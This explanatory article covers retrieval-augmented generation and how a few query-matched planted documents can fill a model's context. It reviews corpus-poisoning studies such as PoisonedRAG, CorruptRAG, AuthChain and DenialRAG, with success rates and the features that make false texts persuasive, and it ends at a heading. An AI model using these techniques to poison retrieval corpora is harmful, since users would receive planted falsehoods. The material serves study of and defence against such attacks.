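# Retrieval competition: how a few query-matched documents can outweigh a large corpus

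## How a retriever chooses the few documents a model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program answers a question by searching a collection of documents and copying the best matches into the prompt of a language model, which writes its answer from them. Companies use RAG to build assistants that draw on their own manuals and records, and AI search products apply the same idea to the web. RAG lets a model use material that is private, or newer than its training data, without retraining. But the model receives only the passages the search returns, often five or ten from a collection that may hold millions.

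Retrieval competition results from that limit. A document can affect the answer only if it outscores enough others to be among the few retrieved. A handful of documents that match the question very closely can therefore displace a much larger number that contradict them.

The *corpus* is the whole collection of documents that the system can search. The *retriever* scores every document in the corpus against the question (the *query*) and returns the k highest-scoring ones, where k is the *retrieval depth*. The *reader* is the language model that writes the answer, and the *context* is the set of retrieved documents as they appear in its prompt.

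### One question, from start to finish

Suppose a health service builds an assistant that searches its library of leaflets, journal articles and patient-forum posts, and someone asks it whether magnets relieve back pain.

Before anyone submits a query, the system cuts every file into chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's hosted search service, gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neighbouring chunks share 400 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next. With these settings, an 8,000-token article becomes 19 chunks. Amazon's comparable service, Bedrock, uses chunks of roughly 300 tokens by default. The retriever scores these chunks rather than whole files, though researchers mostly call the chunks documents or passages.

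The system then indexes each chunk by storing what it needs for scoring, which may be a record of the chunk's words, a numerical summary of its meaning, or both.

Some systems reword the question before searching. OpenAI's optional rewriting, for example, reduces a polite request to its keywords. The retriever then scores the chunks against the query and keeps the top k. Bedrock returns up to five chunks by default, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation*. OpenAI's service returns up to 10, and developers can raise that limit to 50. The system puts those chunks into a prompt with the question, and the model answers. If the system searches only once, the model never sees chunks ranked below the top k.

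### Scoring by shared words

The older way to score a document is to count the query's words in it. The standard formula is BM25, short for "Best Match 25", which Stephen Robertson and others developed in the 1990s and which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive step by step. It adds up one contribution for each query word t that occurs in the document:

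score = sum over t of idf(t) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl/avdl))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, dl is the document's length and avdl is the average length in the corpus. The constants k₁ and b are settings (k₁ has nothing to do with the retrieval depth k). The factor idf, "inverse document frequency", makes rare words count for more. If n of the corpus's N documents contain the word, then

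idf(t) = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose the health library holds 100,000 chunks, of which 100 contain "magnets" and 10,000 contain "pain". With natural logarithms, "magnets" has an idf of 6.9 and "pain" has an idf of 2.2. This example ignores the question's other words and sets k₁ to 1.5 and b to 0.75. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and of b between 0.5 and 0.8 work reasonably well in many circumstances. A chunk of average length that contains each word twice scores 5.2. A chunk of the same length that contains "pain" ten times but doesn't contain "magnets" scores 1.9.

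Repeating a word brings quickly diminishing returns, which Robertson and Zaragoza call saturation. The first occurrence of "magnets" in an average-length chunk adds 2.8 points, and the tenth adds less than 0.1. Longer documents also score lower for the same matches. The chunk that scored 5.2 would score 3.9 if it were twice as long with the same four matching words.

According to *Latent Terms* (2026), BM25 remains surprisingly competitive with neural methods, especially after tuning for the dataset. Its weakness is that it relies on shared words, so a leaflet on "magnetic therapy for lumbar discomfort" scores zero because it has no word in common with the question.

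### Scoring by meaning

Embeddings address that weakness. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. It is produced by a neural network trained to give texts with related meanings similar lists. OpenAI's file-search tool for its Assistants product, for example, uses a shortened list of 256 numbers per chunk by default. The retriever embeds the query with a matching network and looks for the chunks whose lists are closest to the query's.

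Closeness has two common measures. The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both lists, treated as arrows in space, so that only their direction counts. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, give cosine as the usual choice:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

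Dot product and cosine similarity can rank the same documents differently. Suppose the query's embedding is (3, 4), document A's is (4, 3) and document B's is (10, 0). B ranks first by dot product, with 30 to A's 24, but A ranks first by cosine, with 24/25 = 0.96 to B's 30/50 = 0.60. Many systems first scale every embedding to length one, which makes the two rankings identical.

OpenAI's guide gives an example in which word overlap and embeddings rank two sentences in opposite order. For the query "When did we go to the moon?", a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0 per cent on a simple word-overlap measure and 65 per cent on cosine similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40 per cent on word overlap and 28 per cent on cosine similarity.

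However, an embedding score can reflect more than a document's fit to the query. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) compares Wikipedia paragraphs that retrievers tend to favour, whatever the query, with otherwise similar paragraphs that they tend to pass over. A language model wrote queries for both groups, and retrievers trained on examples of relevant documents still found the favoured paragraphs more easily. Two equally relevant documents can therefore have different chances of being retrieved.

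Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the results, which is called hybrid ranking. OpenAI's service uses reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document points for its place in each of the two rankings, with more points for a higher place. The developer can weight one ranking above the other. A system may then use a *reranker*, a second, slower model that typically takes the query and one candidate document together and gives the pair a new score. Running it over a whole corpus would take too much computation, so it only reorders a shortlist from the first search and cannot add documents that the search left out.

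### Why the number of places is small

Every retrieved chunk adds expense and delay. Ten chunks of 800 tokens add 8,000 tokens to each question, and the operator pays for all of them. The system also couldn't give the model the whole health library, because its 100,000 chunks, at 800 tokens each, come to 80 million tokens, while the largest context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) are on the order of a million.

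The less obvious reason for choosing only a few documents is that extra ones can make answers worse. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and six other models on 11 test sets with and without unhelpful text in the prompt. One random document lowered Gemini's average score by 9 per cent. A passage that resembled the question but did not help to answer it lowered the score by 38 per cent. Newer models are also affected. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that documents without the answer cut its base model's factual accuracy by 30 to 40 per cent, and that training on examples with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10 per cent.

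In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how a model's accuracy falls as "hard distractors", passages on the right topic that lack the answer, replace harmless filler in its context. They hid one passage containing the answer in a context of fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens, and varied the mix of distractors and filler in the rest. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred while distractors were still a small share of the mix. For one model on one set of questions, 58 per cent of the total loss had occurred by the time they made up a tenth of it. If every distractor did equal damage, the figure would be 10 per cent.

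Their explanation is based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model distributes weight over the words in front of it. The weights must add up to one, so more weight on a distractor means less on other text. If a hard distractor draws r times the attention of filler, and hard distractors make up a fraction p of the text other than the right passage, attention on the right passage is multiplied by about 1 / (1 + p(r − 1)). With r = 30, that attention falls by 74 per cent when a tenth of the other text is hard distractors, and by 97 per cent when all of it is. The near misses further down a retriever's ranking are hard distractors, which gives builders a good reason to retrieve only the top few documents.

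Most systems retrieve the same number of documents, k, for every question, according to Song, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k*. Taguchi and colleagues say the practitioner chooses the value of k. A fixed k is simple and works with any reader model. Its drawback, according to Xia (2026) in *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems*, is that easy questions get more documents than they need and hard ones too few. Researchers have proposed several ways to vary k. For example, Taguchi and colleagues sort the scores, cut the list at the largest drop and add five more documents for safety.

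### What the score leaves out

A retriever of this kind measures how well a text fits a question, not whether the text is true. A forum post recommending magnets for back pain and a clinical trial that found no benefit use much the same words, and their embeddings will probably be close together too. Later stages do not necessarily correct for this. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG systems as treating every retrieved passage as trustworthy by default.

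The score also doesn't depend on who wrote the text, unless the operator adds that information to the text matching. Robertson and Zaragoza show how to do this, for example by adding a term for how many web pages link to a document, and Bedrock lets developers filter on stored details such as author or date. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also treat checks on where a document came from as a separate layer of defence, and one that has been little studied. Of the 64 papers on attacks in their survey, 42 describe attacks that start by planting material in the corpus, while four of the 56 papers on defences describe methods that work mainly by protecting the corpus.

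The retriever scores each document alone, so it cannot detect that the second result repeats the first. Of the retriever's omissions, this one matters most for retrieval competition. BM25 is built on the assumption that a document's relevance is "assessable without reference to other documents", which Robertson and Zaragoza themselves call arguable. Ranking by embedding similarity also scores each document separately. Five rewordings of one paragraph get similar scores, and if the original ranks near the top, the rewordings probably will too. Even files with no deliberate repetition can produce redundant results, since neighbouring 800-token chunks with a 400-token overlap share half their text. *Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval* (2025) lists redundant results among the faults of a fixed k. Some systems add a rule that favours variety, but plain top-k ranking does not.

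### Corpus share and context share

The *corpus share* of a side or source is the fraction of all documents in the corpus that belong to it, and its *context share* is the fraction of the k retrieved documents that belong to it. Comparing the two shows how much the makeup of the retrieved documents differs from that of the corpus.

Return to the health library. Suppose 400 of its 100,000 chunks say that magnets do not relieve back pain, and someone adds five that say they do. The five have a corpus share of 0.005 per cent. Even among the chunks that take a position on the question, they are outnumbered 80 to one. Now let k be 5. To be read, a newcomer must beat the *entry score*, which is the score of the document currently in k-th place. If each of the five new chunks scores higher than the best of the 400, the five fill the context. Their context share is 100 per cent and that of the 400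 is zero, although nobody deleted or altered any of them. This loss of places is *crowding out*. The ratio of 400 to five appears nowhere in the calculation, which compares only the scores at the top of the list. (With k at 10, the same five chunks could hold at most half the context.)

Gaps this large also occur in real document collections. According to Munir and colleagues' summary of the PoisonedRAG experiments, five planted texts per question were enough to dominate the results from collections the size of Wikipedia.

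Documents that make up far less than one per cent of a corpus can thus fill the model's entire context, and researchers disagree about what then determines how much influence they have. One view is that the ranking does, because whichever documents rank in the top k largely determine the system's answer. Another is that the model reading them does, because it may weigh the documents against one another and against what it learned in training, and may reject them. A third is that the surrounding corpus does, because the strength of the competing documents on a particular question determines how hard it is to reach the top k and what else the model reads.

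## The view that ranking decides influence

People who hold that ranking decides influence can accept that the reader's judgement matters, but they argue that the reader can judge only what the retriever has selected.

The case for this view is mostly arithmetic, which implies that a few well-matched documents can take every place in the context, almost regardless of the corpus's size. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *PoisonedRAG* on collections of up to 21 million texts.

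### From scores to places

When a system searches once and passes the k highest-scoring documents to the reader, a document reaches the reader only if fewer than k others outscore it. *AdaWidth* (Yang and Zhao, 2026) uses the same rule to work out how much of each embedding a search needs to compare. In its version, a relevant document drops out of the top k exactly when k irrelevant ones overtake it.

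Documents below the entry score therefore don't affect what the reader receives, however many there are. Suppose the five best chunks in the health library on magnets and back pain score 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.62, so the entry score is 0.62. If someone adds 50,000 chunks that each score 0.61, the new chunks make up a third of the corpus, but the reader still receives the same five. A single new chunk scoring 0.63 would replace the one at 0.62.

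The general rule needs two more letters. Let m added documents all have the score a, and let h be the number of existing documents that score above a. Those h documents take the first places, and the added ones take what remains:

places taken = min(m, k − h) if h is less than k, and zero otherwise

If the added documents outscore the whole corpus, h is zero and their context share is min(m, k)/k. At a depth of five, three such documents have a context share of 60 per cent and five have 100 per cent. Adding 195 more, for a total of two hundred, does not raise the share for this question. The formula does not include corpus size, and a larger corpus changes the share only if it contains more documents that score above a.

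Word-based scoring is a partial exception. An embedding score usually depends only on the query and the document, but BM25 also uses counts from the whole corpus. Adding documents can therefore change these statistics as well as the ranks, as *Context-Triggered Associative Retrieval through Lexical Conditioning* (2026) points out. If 1,000 chunks about fridge magnets were added to the health library, the word "magnets" would occur in 1,100 of 101,000 chunks instead of 100 of 100,000, and its idf would fall from 6.9 to 4.5. Chunks that mention pain but not magnets would then rise relative to chunks that mention both. The top five could change even if it included none of the new chunks.

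### Why volume is a weak defence

Whether a large enough corpus will always contain a document that outscores a new one depends on how quickly the top scores rise as the corpus grows.

*Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) gives a simple model, developed for image search, of how a document's rank depends on corpus size. Let x be the chance that a random item outscores a particular document. In a corpus of N random items, an average of N × x will outscore it. The document therefore stays in the top k until N reaches about k/x. For example, if one random item in a million outscores it, it stays in the top five until the corpus holds about five million items. If the draws are independent, the number of items that outscore it follows a binomial distribution.

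For a document that matches the query very closely, x can be far smaller than one in a million. How small depends on the shape of the score distribution. There is some reason to expect a bell curve, because a dot product is a sum of hundreds of terms, and such sums tend to have that shape if the terms are not too strongly related. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025) uses this argument to show that a query's similarity scores across a whole collection are approximately bell-shaped, with a correction for related terms. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives nearly the same shape for the scores of embeddings that point in random directions. With 768 numbers per embedding, those scores would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of only 0.036.

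The tail of a bell curve thins out very fast. The chance that a score lies more than z spreads above the average shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−z²/2). The best of N scores should lie near the point where N times this chance equals one, which gives

z ≈ √(2 ln N)

The best score therefore rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the corpus size. At realistic sizes this shortcut puts the best score too high. A closer approximation, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, is

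z ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

As an idealised example, suppose that scores are independent and bell-shaped, with a mean of 0.30 and a spread of 0.08, and that k is 5. These numbers are invented. Someone adds five documents that each score 0.80. The table gives the expected best and fifth-best scores among the existing documents. The fifth-best score is the entry score before the addition, and it comes from a formula by Blom that *gaussian order statistics* (2023) sets out.

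| Existing documents | Expected best score | Expected entry score | Places taken by the five added documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.609 | 0.565 | 5 of 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.689 | 0.655 | 5 of 5 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.756 | 0.727 | 5 of 5 |

Increasing the corpus from 10,000 documents to a million raises the best score from about 0.61 to about 0.69, and the next hundredfold increase adds less. A score of 0.80 is 6.25 standard deviations above the mean, so only about two random documents in ten billion would exceed it. A corpus of a million has about one chance in 5,000 of containing such a document. The operator would need about five billion documents to expect one on average.

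If only three documents arrive at 0.80 instead, they take three of the five places, a context share of 60 per cent, and the two best existing documents take the other two. The result is the same whether there are 10,000 existing documents or a million.

If five documents are again added, but the corpus also contains ten opposing documents that score 0.82, the opposing documents fill all five places and the added documents get none. In a corpus of a million, those ten are 0.001 per cent of the total, yet they keep out the added documents, which the other 999,990 could not do. If there were only three opposing documents, they would take three places and leave two for the added documents. The places go to whichever documents score highest for the question, whether or not they are new, and an operator can write high-scoring documents too.

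### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that the existing documents are random draws from one bell curve. The chunks that could rank near the top for a question about magnets and back pain are mostly about that subject, and their scores form a separate, much higher cluster. Suppose the library's 400 chunks on the subject average 0.60 with a spread of 0.06. The expected best of those 400 is about 0.78, well above the 0.69 that a million random documents produce. With 4,000 such chunks, an average of about two would score above 0.80 and displace added documents. Having more documents on the topic therefore protects better than having more documents in general, though in this example it takes ten times as many relevant chunks to displace about two of the added documents.

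In real collections, ordinary relevant documents lose places as the corpus grows, so the idealised example understates how much size affects them. *As We May Search* (2026) measured how well embedding search ranked relevant documents in corpora of increasing size, using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. The score fell from 0.990 with 1,000 documents to 0.910 with 100,000 and 0.736 with a million.

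Meivar and Avidan's image experiments help separate ordinary matches from very close ones. They analysed 1,232 queries, each with one or more correct images, against 100 million unrelated photographs, using five embedding models. Depending on the model, 37 to 55 per cent of queries had a correct image that none of the 100 million outranked. For the others, accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in the collection. Text collections may behave differently, but the formula predicts this split, since only documents with a tiny x survive almost any increase in volume.

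The same experiments allow a direct comparison between adding competitors and choosing harder ones. For a model called DINOv3-L, mean average precision (another accuracy score from 0 to 1) was 0.374 with five million randomly chosen photographs in the collection and 0.266 with all 100 million. With the five million photographs that were hardest to tell from the correct images, it was 0.311. Replacing random competitors with hard ones therefore lowered the score by 0.063, more than half the 0.108 drop from adding 95 million photographs.

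Embeddings may also fall short of the ideal in ways that cause irrelevant text to score highly more often. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (2020) showed that false matches become more likely as a collection grows and as embeddings get shorter. The retrievers it tested could even return strings of random letters. Their error rates were far above the theoretical minimum, which indicated that the embeddings used only a small part of the available space. Retrievers have changed since 2020, but the result is a reason not to take a figure such as "five billion documents" literally.

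The independence assumption also fails, because real collections contain near-copies. Yang and Zhao note that whether one near-duplicate outscores a given document is strongly correlated with whether the others do. This correlation doesn't change the average number of higher-scoring documents, but it makes the actual number vary more. If an operator has twenty copies of a rebuttal, probably either most of them will outscore the new document or few will. Twenty different rebuttals would give much more protection, because each would have its own chance of matching the question well.

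Finally, large systems seldom compare the query with every document. They use an index to search only part of the collection and return an approximate top k, as *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* explains. Such a search occasionally misses a document that belongs in the top k, so a high score makes a document very likely to enter the context but doesn't guarantee it.

### The PoisonedRAG experiment

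Zou and colleagues tried to make a RAG system give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. They took 100 questions with short factual answers, such as the release date of a phone, from each of three public test sets. The corpus for Natural Questions had about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, the one for HotpotQA had 5.2 million, and the one for MS MARCO had 8.8 million passages from the web.

For each question, GPT-4 invented a wrong answer, and the researchers checked that it was wrong. They added five short texts supporting that answer to the corpus. The retriever returned five texts (k = 5), and the reader answered from those. In the main setting, the attacker could not see the corpus, the retriever or the reader. An attack counted as successful if the reader's reply contained the planted answer. The researchers also judged replies by hand and got similar success rates. Without planted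 texts, the system correctly answered 70 per cent of the Natural Questions items, 80 per cent of the HotpotQA items and 83 per cent of the MS MARCO items.

Five texts among 2.7 million have a corpus share of about two in a million. The researchers planted five texts per question and retrieved five, so the average fraction of planted texts that reached the context equals their average context share. The results below are for PaLM 2, the Google model used as the main reader. The last three rows use the same questions with a much larger corpus, made from a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia.

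| Questions from | Corpus | Context share of planted texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 91% |
| Natural Questions | 21 million | 95% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 21 million | 100% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 21 million | 95% | 94% |

The first three rows are weak evidence about corpus size because the questions change along with the corpus. The larger Wikipedia corpus allows a fairer comparison. For Natural Questions, a corpus nearly eight times as large reduced the planted texts' share of the context by only one percentage point. For MS MARCO, the share rose from 89 to 95 per cent even though the corpus more than doubled in size. This is probably because MS MARCO's own passages come from web search results and match its questions more closely than Wikipedia does. If so,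 the planted texts had stronger competition in the smaller corpus.

The planted texts had almost no effect outside their own questions. For 1,000 other Natural Questions items, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3 per cent, and no answers changed. The entry-score argument implies this result, since a text that outscores millions of passages on one question scores below the cutoff on nearly all others.

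All eight readers in the main experiment, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2, date from 2023. The attack succeeded against them 88 to 99 per cent of the time in the same setting, but these rates are poor evidence of how often a current model would repeat a planted answer. The planted texts' share of the context is less affected by the readers' age, because the retriever selects the texts before the reader receives them. On Natural Questions, three retrievers gave the planted texts 96 to 98 per cent of the places in the context. Those retrievers are also several years old, and a newer one might rank the texts differently.

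The basic derivation covers a system that searches once. Zou and colleagues also tested an agent, a program in which the model decides what to search for and can search again after reading the results. The success rate was 72 per cent on Natural Questions, 58 per cent on HotpotQA and 52 per cent on MS MARCO. An agent's searches may not use the wording of the user's question, and each search returns a new top five, so planted texts have to take all five places in more than one search to fill everything the model reads.

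### The claim, the question, and both together

Each planted text in the main experiment combined the question with a short passage asserting the wrong answer. Zou and colleagues also tested each part alone, again with five texts per question and PaLM 2 as the reader.

| Planted text | Result | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | Context share | 48% | 99% | 36% |
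| | Success rate | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Question alone | Context share | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Success rate | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| Both together | Context share | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| | Success rate | 97% | 99% | 91% |

On Natural Questions, texts containing only the claim filled about half the retrieved places and succeeded 69 per cent of the time. When the texts also included the question, they filled 96 per cent of the places and succeeded 97 per cent of the time. MS MARCO shows the same pattern, with a larger gain. Both versions made the same kind of assertion, so the simplest explanation for the higher success rate is that more of the texts reached the reader.

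Zou and colleagues suspect that repeating the question also makes a text more persuasive to the reader, so better retrieval may not account for the whole gain. The HotpotQA results partly test this. HotpotQA questions tend to be long and to name particular people or works, so a passage that answers one probably shares much of its wording anyway. There the claim alone already filled 99 per cent of the places and succeeded every time, and adding the question brought no improvement. This is consistent with poor retrieval having limited the claim on the other two sets, but a success rate of 100 per cent left no room for improvement.

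When the planted texts contained only the question, the retriever returned them every time and they filled the whole context. But they gave the model no answer to repeat, and the planted answer appeared in only 2 to 6 per cent of replies. Getting texts into the context is therefore not enough to plant an answer. These texts may still have done harm that the success rate does not measure. They displaced every passage that could have supplied the correct answer, so the model had only five copies of the question and what it had learned in training.

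In a system that searches once, a document can influence the answer only if that search retrieves it. The experiment shows that this requirement matters in practice, since the same sort of false claim succeeded far more often on two of the three question sets once it reached the reader more reliably. The researchers also planted strings of characters that they had tuned to make a reader produce the wrong answer, without regard to retrieval. None reached the context, and the success rate was 1 to 2 per cent.

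The longer technical report, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), also varies how many of the five texts given to the reader are planted. On Natural Questions, the success rate was 48 per cent with one planted text, 76 per cent with two, 84 per cent with three and 100 per cent with all five. More places therefore bring more influence, as the ranking view predicts, but the relation is far from proportional. One planted text, with a context share of 20 per cent, produced the attacker's answer nearly half the time. This helps to explain how the claim alone could succeed on 69 per cent of questions with only 48 per cent of the places. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also reports effective attacks with one planted text per question. Success also fell, though not to zero, when the reader received many more than five texts, and rewording the question reduced it only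 moderately.

The ranking view has more trouble explaining why the answer can change when the context stays the same. *PoisonedRAG* describes a question about the name of a chemical ion for which every retrieved text was planted. The text called it the sulfate ion but mentioned in passing that it was "typically known as the acetate ion", and GPT-3.5 gave the correct name, acetate. Zou and colleagues also ran the attack on Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess retrieved texts before relying on them. On Natural Questions the planted texts again took 96 per cent of the places, but the attack succeeded 77 per cent of the time with Self-RAG and 78 per cent with CRAG, compared with 97 per cent in the basic system. The ranking was identical, so the difference must have arisen after retrieval.

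## The view that the reading model decides

On this view, a document that reaches the context may still not determine the answer. The retriever chooses the documents, but the reading model has to produce one answer from texts that may disagree. For example, *PoisonedRAG* describes asking GPT-4 who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?". The context included a planted text crediting John Newton and an ordinary passage crediting William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered Dix.

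The most useful evidence comes from tests that keep retrieval nearly constant, either by giving several reading models the same documents or by giving one model different documents that the retriever returns about equally often. Ranking then explains little of any difference in the answers. The difference could come from the number of passages on each side, their content, or what the model learned in training.

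### Counting passages

The simplest possibility is that the reading model gives whichever answer most passages support. *PoisonedRAG* offers some evidence on this from a test that varied how many of the five passages were planted. The first two rows of the table show the predictions of two simple rules, and the other rows show how often PaLM 2 gave the planted answer.

| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
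|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the majority always won | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| If success matched context share | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

Numbers matter on all three question sets, but neither rule predicts how well a single planted text does.

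One likely reason is that the other four texts do not all support the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the top five texts for each of 50 Natural Questions items supported the correct answer, with nothing planted. For most questions, fewer than three did. A single planted text may therefore compete with one or two texts that support the correct answer rather than four, and the model's output may still depend on how many passages give each answer.

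If so, adding correct texts should make false ones succeed less often. In the same work, one plain false text per question succeeded 69 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini, but the rate fell to 14 per cent when a defence added texts supporting the correct answer.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) varied the ratio of unaltered to altered documents. It took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval, changed the correct answer to a wrong one in genuine documents, and mixed these with unaltered documents. On average across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the wrong answer appeared in 32 per cent of replies when there were equal numbers of each, 13 per cent when there were two unaltered documents for every altered one, and 9 per cent when there were three.

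A second experiment put the correct documents in the minority. The same three models answered correctly 80 per cent of the time when correct and false documents were equal in number, and 73 per cent of the time when false documents outnumbered correct ones three to one. If the models only counted documents, a minority would succeed about as often whether it was correct or false, but the false minority in the first experiment succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different questions and different methods of producing false documents, but counting alone could hardly explain so large a gap.

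A method called RobustRAG gives another reason to doubt that reading models simply count the passages supporting each answer. It splits the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers by vote. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted one false document per question in a system that retrieved five. GPT-5.2 repeated the false answer 62 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the question set, when it read the passages together, and 8 to 37 per cent of the time with RobustRAG. If the model already counted passages when reading them together, RobustRAG would have made much less difference.

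### How passages compete for attention

Passages can also interfere with one another. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked small open models for the code. Neutral text barely reduced accuracy, and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at least 96 per cent accurate even in the longest contexts. When Liu replaced the neutral text with statements in the same format as the original, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent.

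The contradictory statements caused nearly all the loss of accuracy. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models tested were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time when no other statement gave the river a code, but only 25 to 52 per cent of the time when at least one did. The first contradictory statement had the largest effect. On average (a geometric mean), one such statement cut the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B assigned to the right code to about a quarter of what it was without surrounding text. Two cut it to about a tenth, and six or more to about 3 per cent.

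Liu also measured how much of the model's attention remained on the right statement. Depending on the model, this accounted for 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in the loss, while context length accounted for 2 to 8 per cent. This fits the idea that passages compete for limited attention, but Liu did not change the attention directly, so the result cannot show that changes in attention caused the errors.

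The test is also limited in a more basic way as a guide to RAG, because nothing in the context marks 4821 as the true code and even a perfect reader would have to guess. The result shows that contradictions do far more harm than unrelated text, but not how well a model chooses between contradictory statements when it has some reason to prefer one.

With real passages, the measured effect of competition is smaller. One test used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Replacing strong competitors with weaker ones, while keeping the number and length of passages fixed, raised exact-match accuracy by 6 points for the model Phi-2 and 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. So part of the original loss came from the content of the other passages rather than the amount of text.

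Retrievers tend to select strong competitors. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave models a passage that lacked the answer to a question and told them to abstain if they could not find it. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answered anyway. Higher-ranked irrelevant passages were more distracting on average, and adding a reranker made those near the top even more distracting. Placing a highly distracting passage beside one that contained the answer lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points across seven models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

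This finding makes it harder to decide between the two views. If high-ranking documents are also harder for the reading model to dismiss, comparing them with low-ranking documents will overstate the effect of ranking, because some of the difference arises during reading.

### One document against several

Researchers have also compared false documents that the retriever returns about equally often but that differ in how they support the wrong answer. The baseline is one text in the style of *PoisonedRAG* that simply states the wrong answer.

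CorruptRAG, the attack introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also plants one text per question, but its text presents the correct answer as out of date. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned the plain text for 99 per cent of questions and the CorruptRAG text for 98 per cent. With GPT-4o as the reader, the plain text succeeded 52 per cent of the time and the main version of CorruptRAG 89 per cent, a gap that ranking cannot explain.

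Adding more opposing passages also weakened CorruptRAG less, because its text gives the reading model a reason to disregard them. This defence cut the plain text's success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 69 to 14 per cent, but it cut the rates for CorruptRAG's two versions only from 97 and 95 per cent to about 80.

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, relies on apparent authority. Its document addresses every part of the question, attributes the false answer to a respected institution and gives it a recent date. Averaged across six readers, its success rate was 78 to 87 per cent, depending on the question set, compared with 45 to 60 per cent for the plain text, even though the retriever returned it two or three percentage points less often than the plain text. In the experiment with 118 questions, adding signs of authority to the altered documents raised their success rate from 9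 to 45 per cent when correct documents outnumbered them three to one.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, planted documents that tell a story about how experts revised the accepted answer. On Natural Questions, one of these documents ranked first for 47 per cent of questions, compared with 90 per cent for plain texts. But the ToxicRAG documents succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time, and the plain ones only 30 to 46 per cent.

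The test is only weak evidence that planted texts can influence the answer without ranking first. The corpus held at most 127 ordinary passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was planted. Lu and colleagues also counted any planted text in first place, even one written for a different question. The four readers had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each figure comes from a single run.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a document that names the correct answer and dismisses it as a common mistake. When the document still asserted the false answer but left out this denial, the success rate fell by an average of 17 points across four reading models and three question sets.

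They also moved the document through all five positions in the context. Its success rate stayed between 93 and 95 per cent with Mistral-7B and between 89 and 93 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. For these two small models, the document's position made little difference once it had reached the context. Surrounding it with up to 19 ordinary passages made little difference either.

The false documents in CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and DenialRAG all explain why other sources disagree. Ordinary passages rarely do this. An article that gives the number of episodes in a television season has no reason to rebut a wrong count that nobody has proposed. The false document may therefore be the only one in the context that discusses the disagreement, which could explain how it outweighs several that just state the right answer.

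Correct documents can also gain influence through their content. *One Shot Dominance* rewrote correct documents so that each covered every element of the question and how the elements connect. This raised accuracy from 73 to about 83 per cent when false documents outnumbered correct ones three to one. An operator who knows which false claims are circulating could also write passages that address them, although these experiments did not test that.

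### What the model already knows

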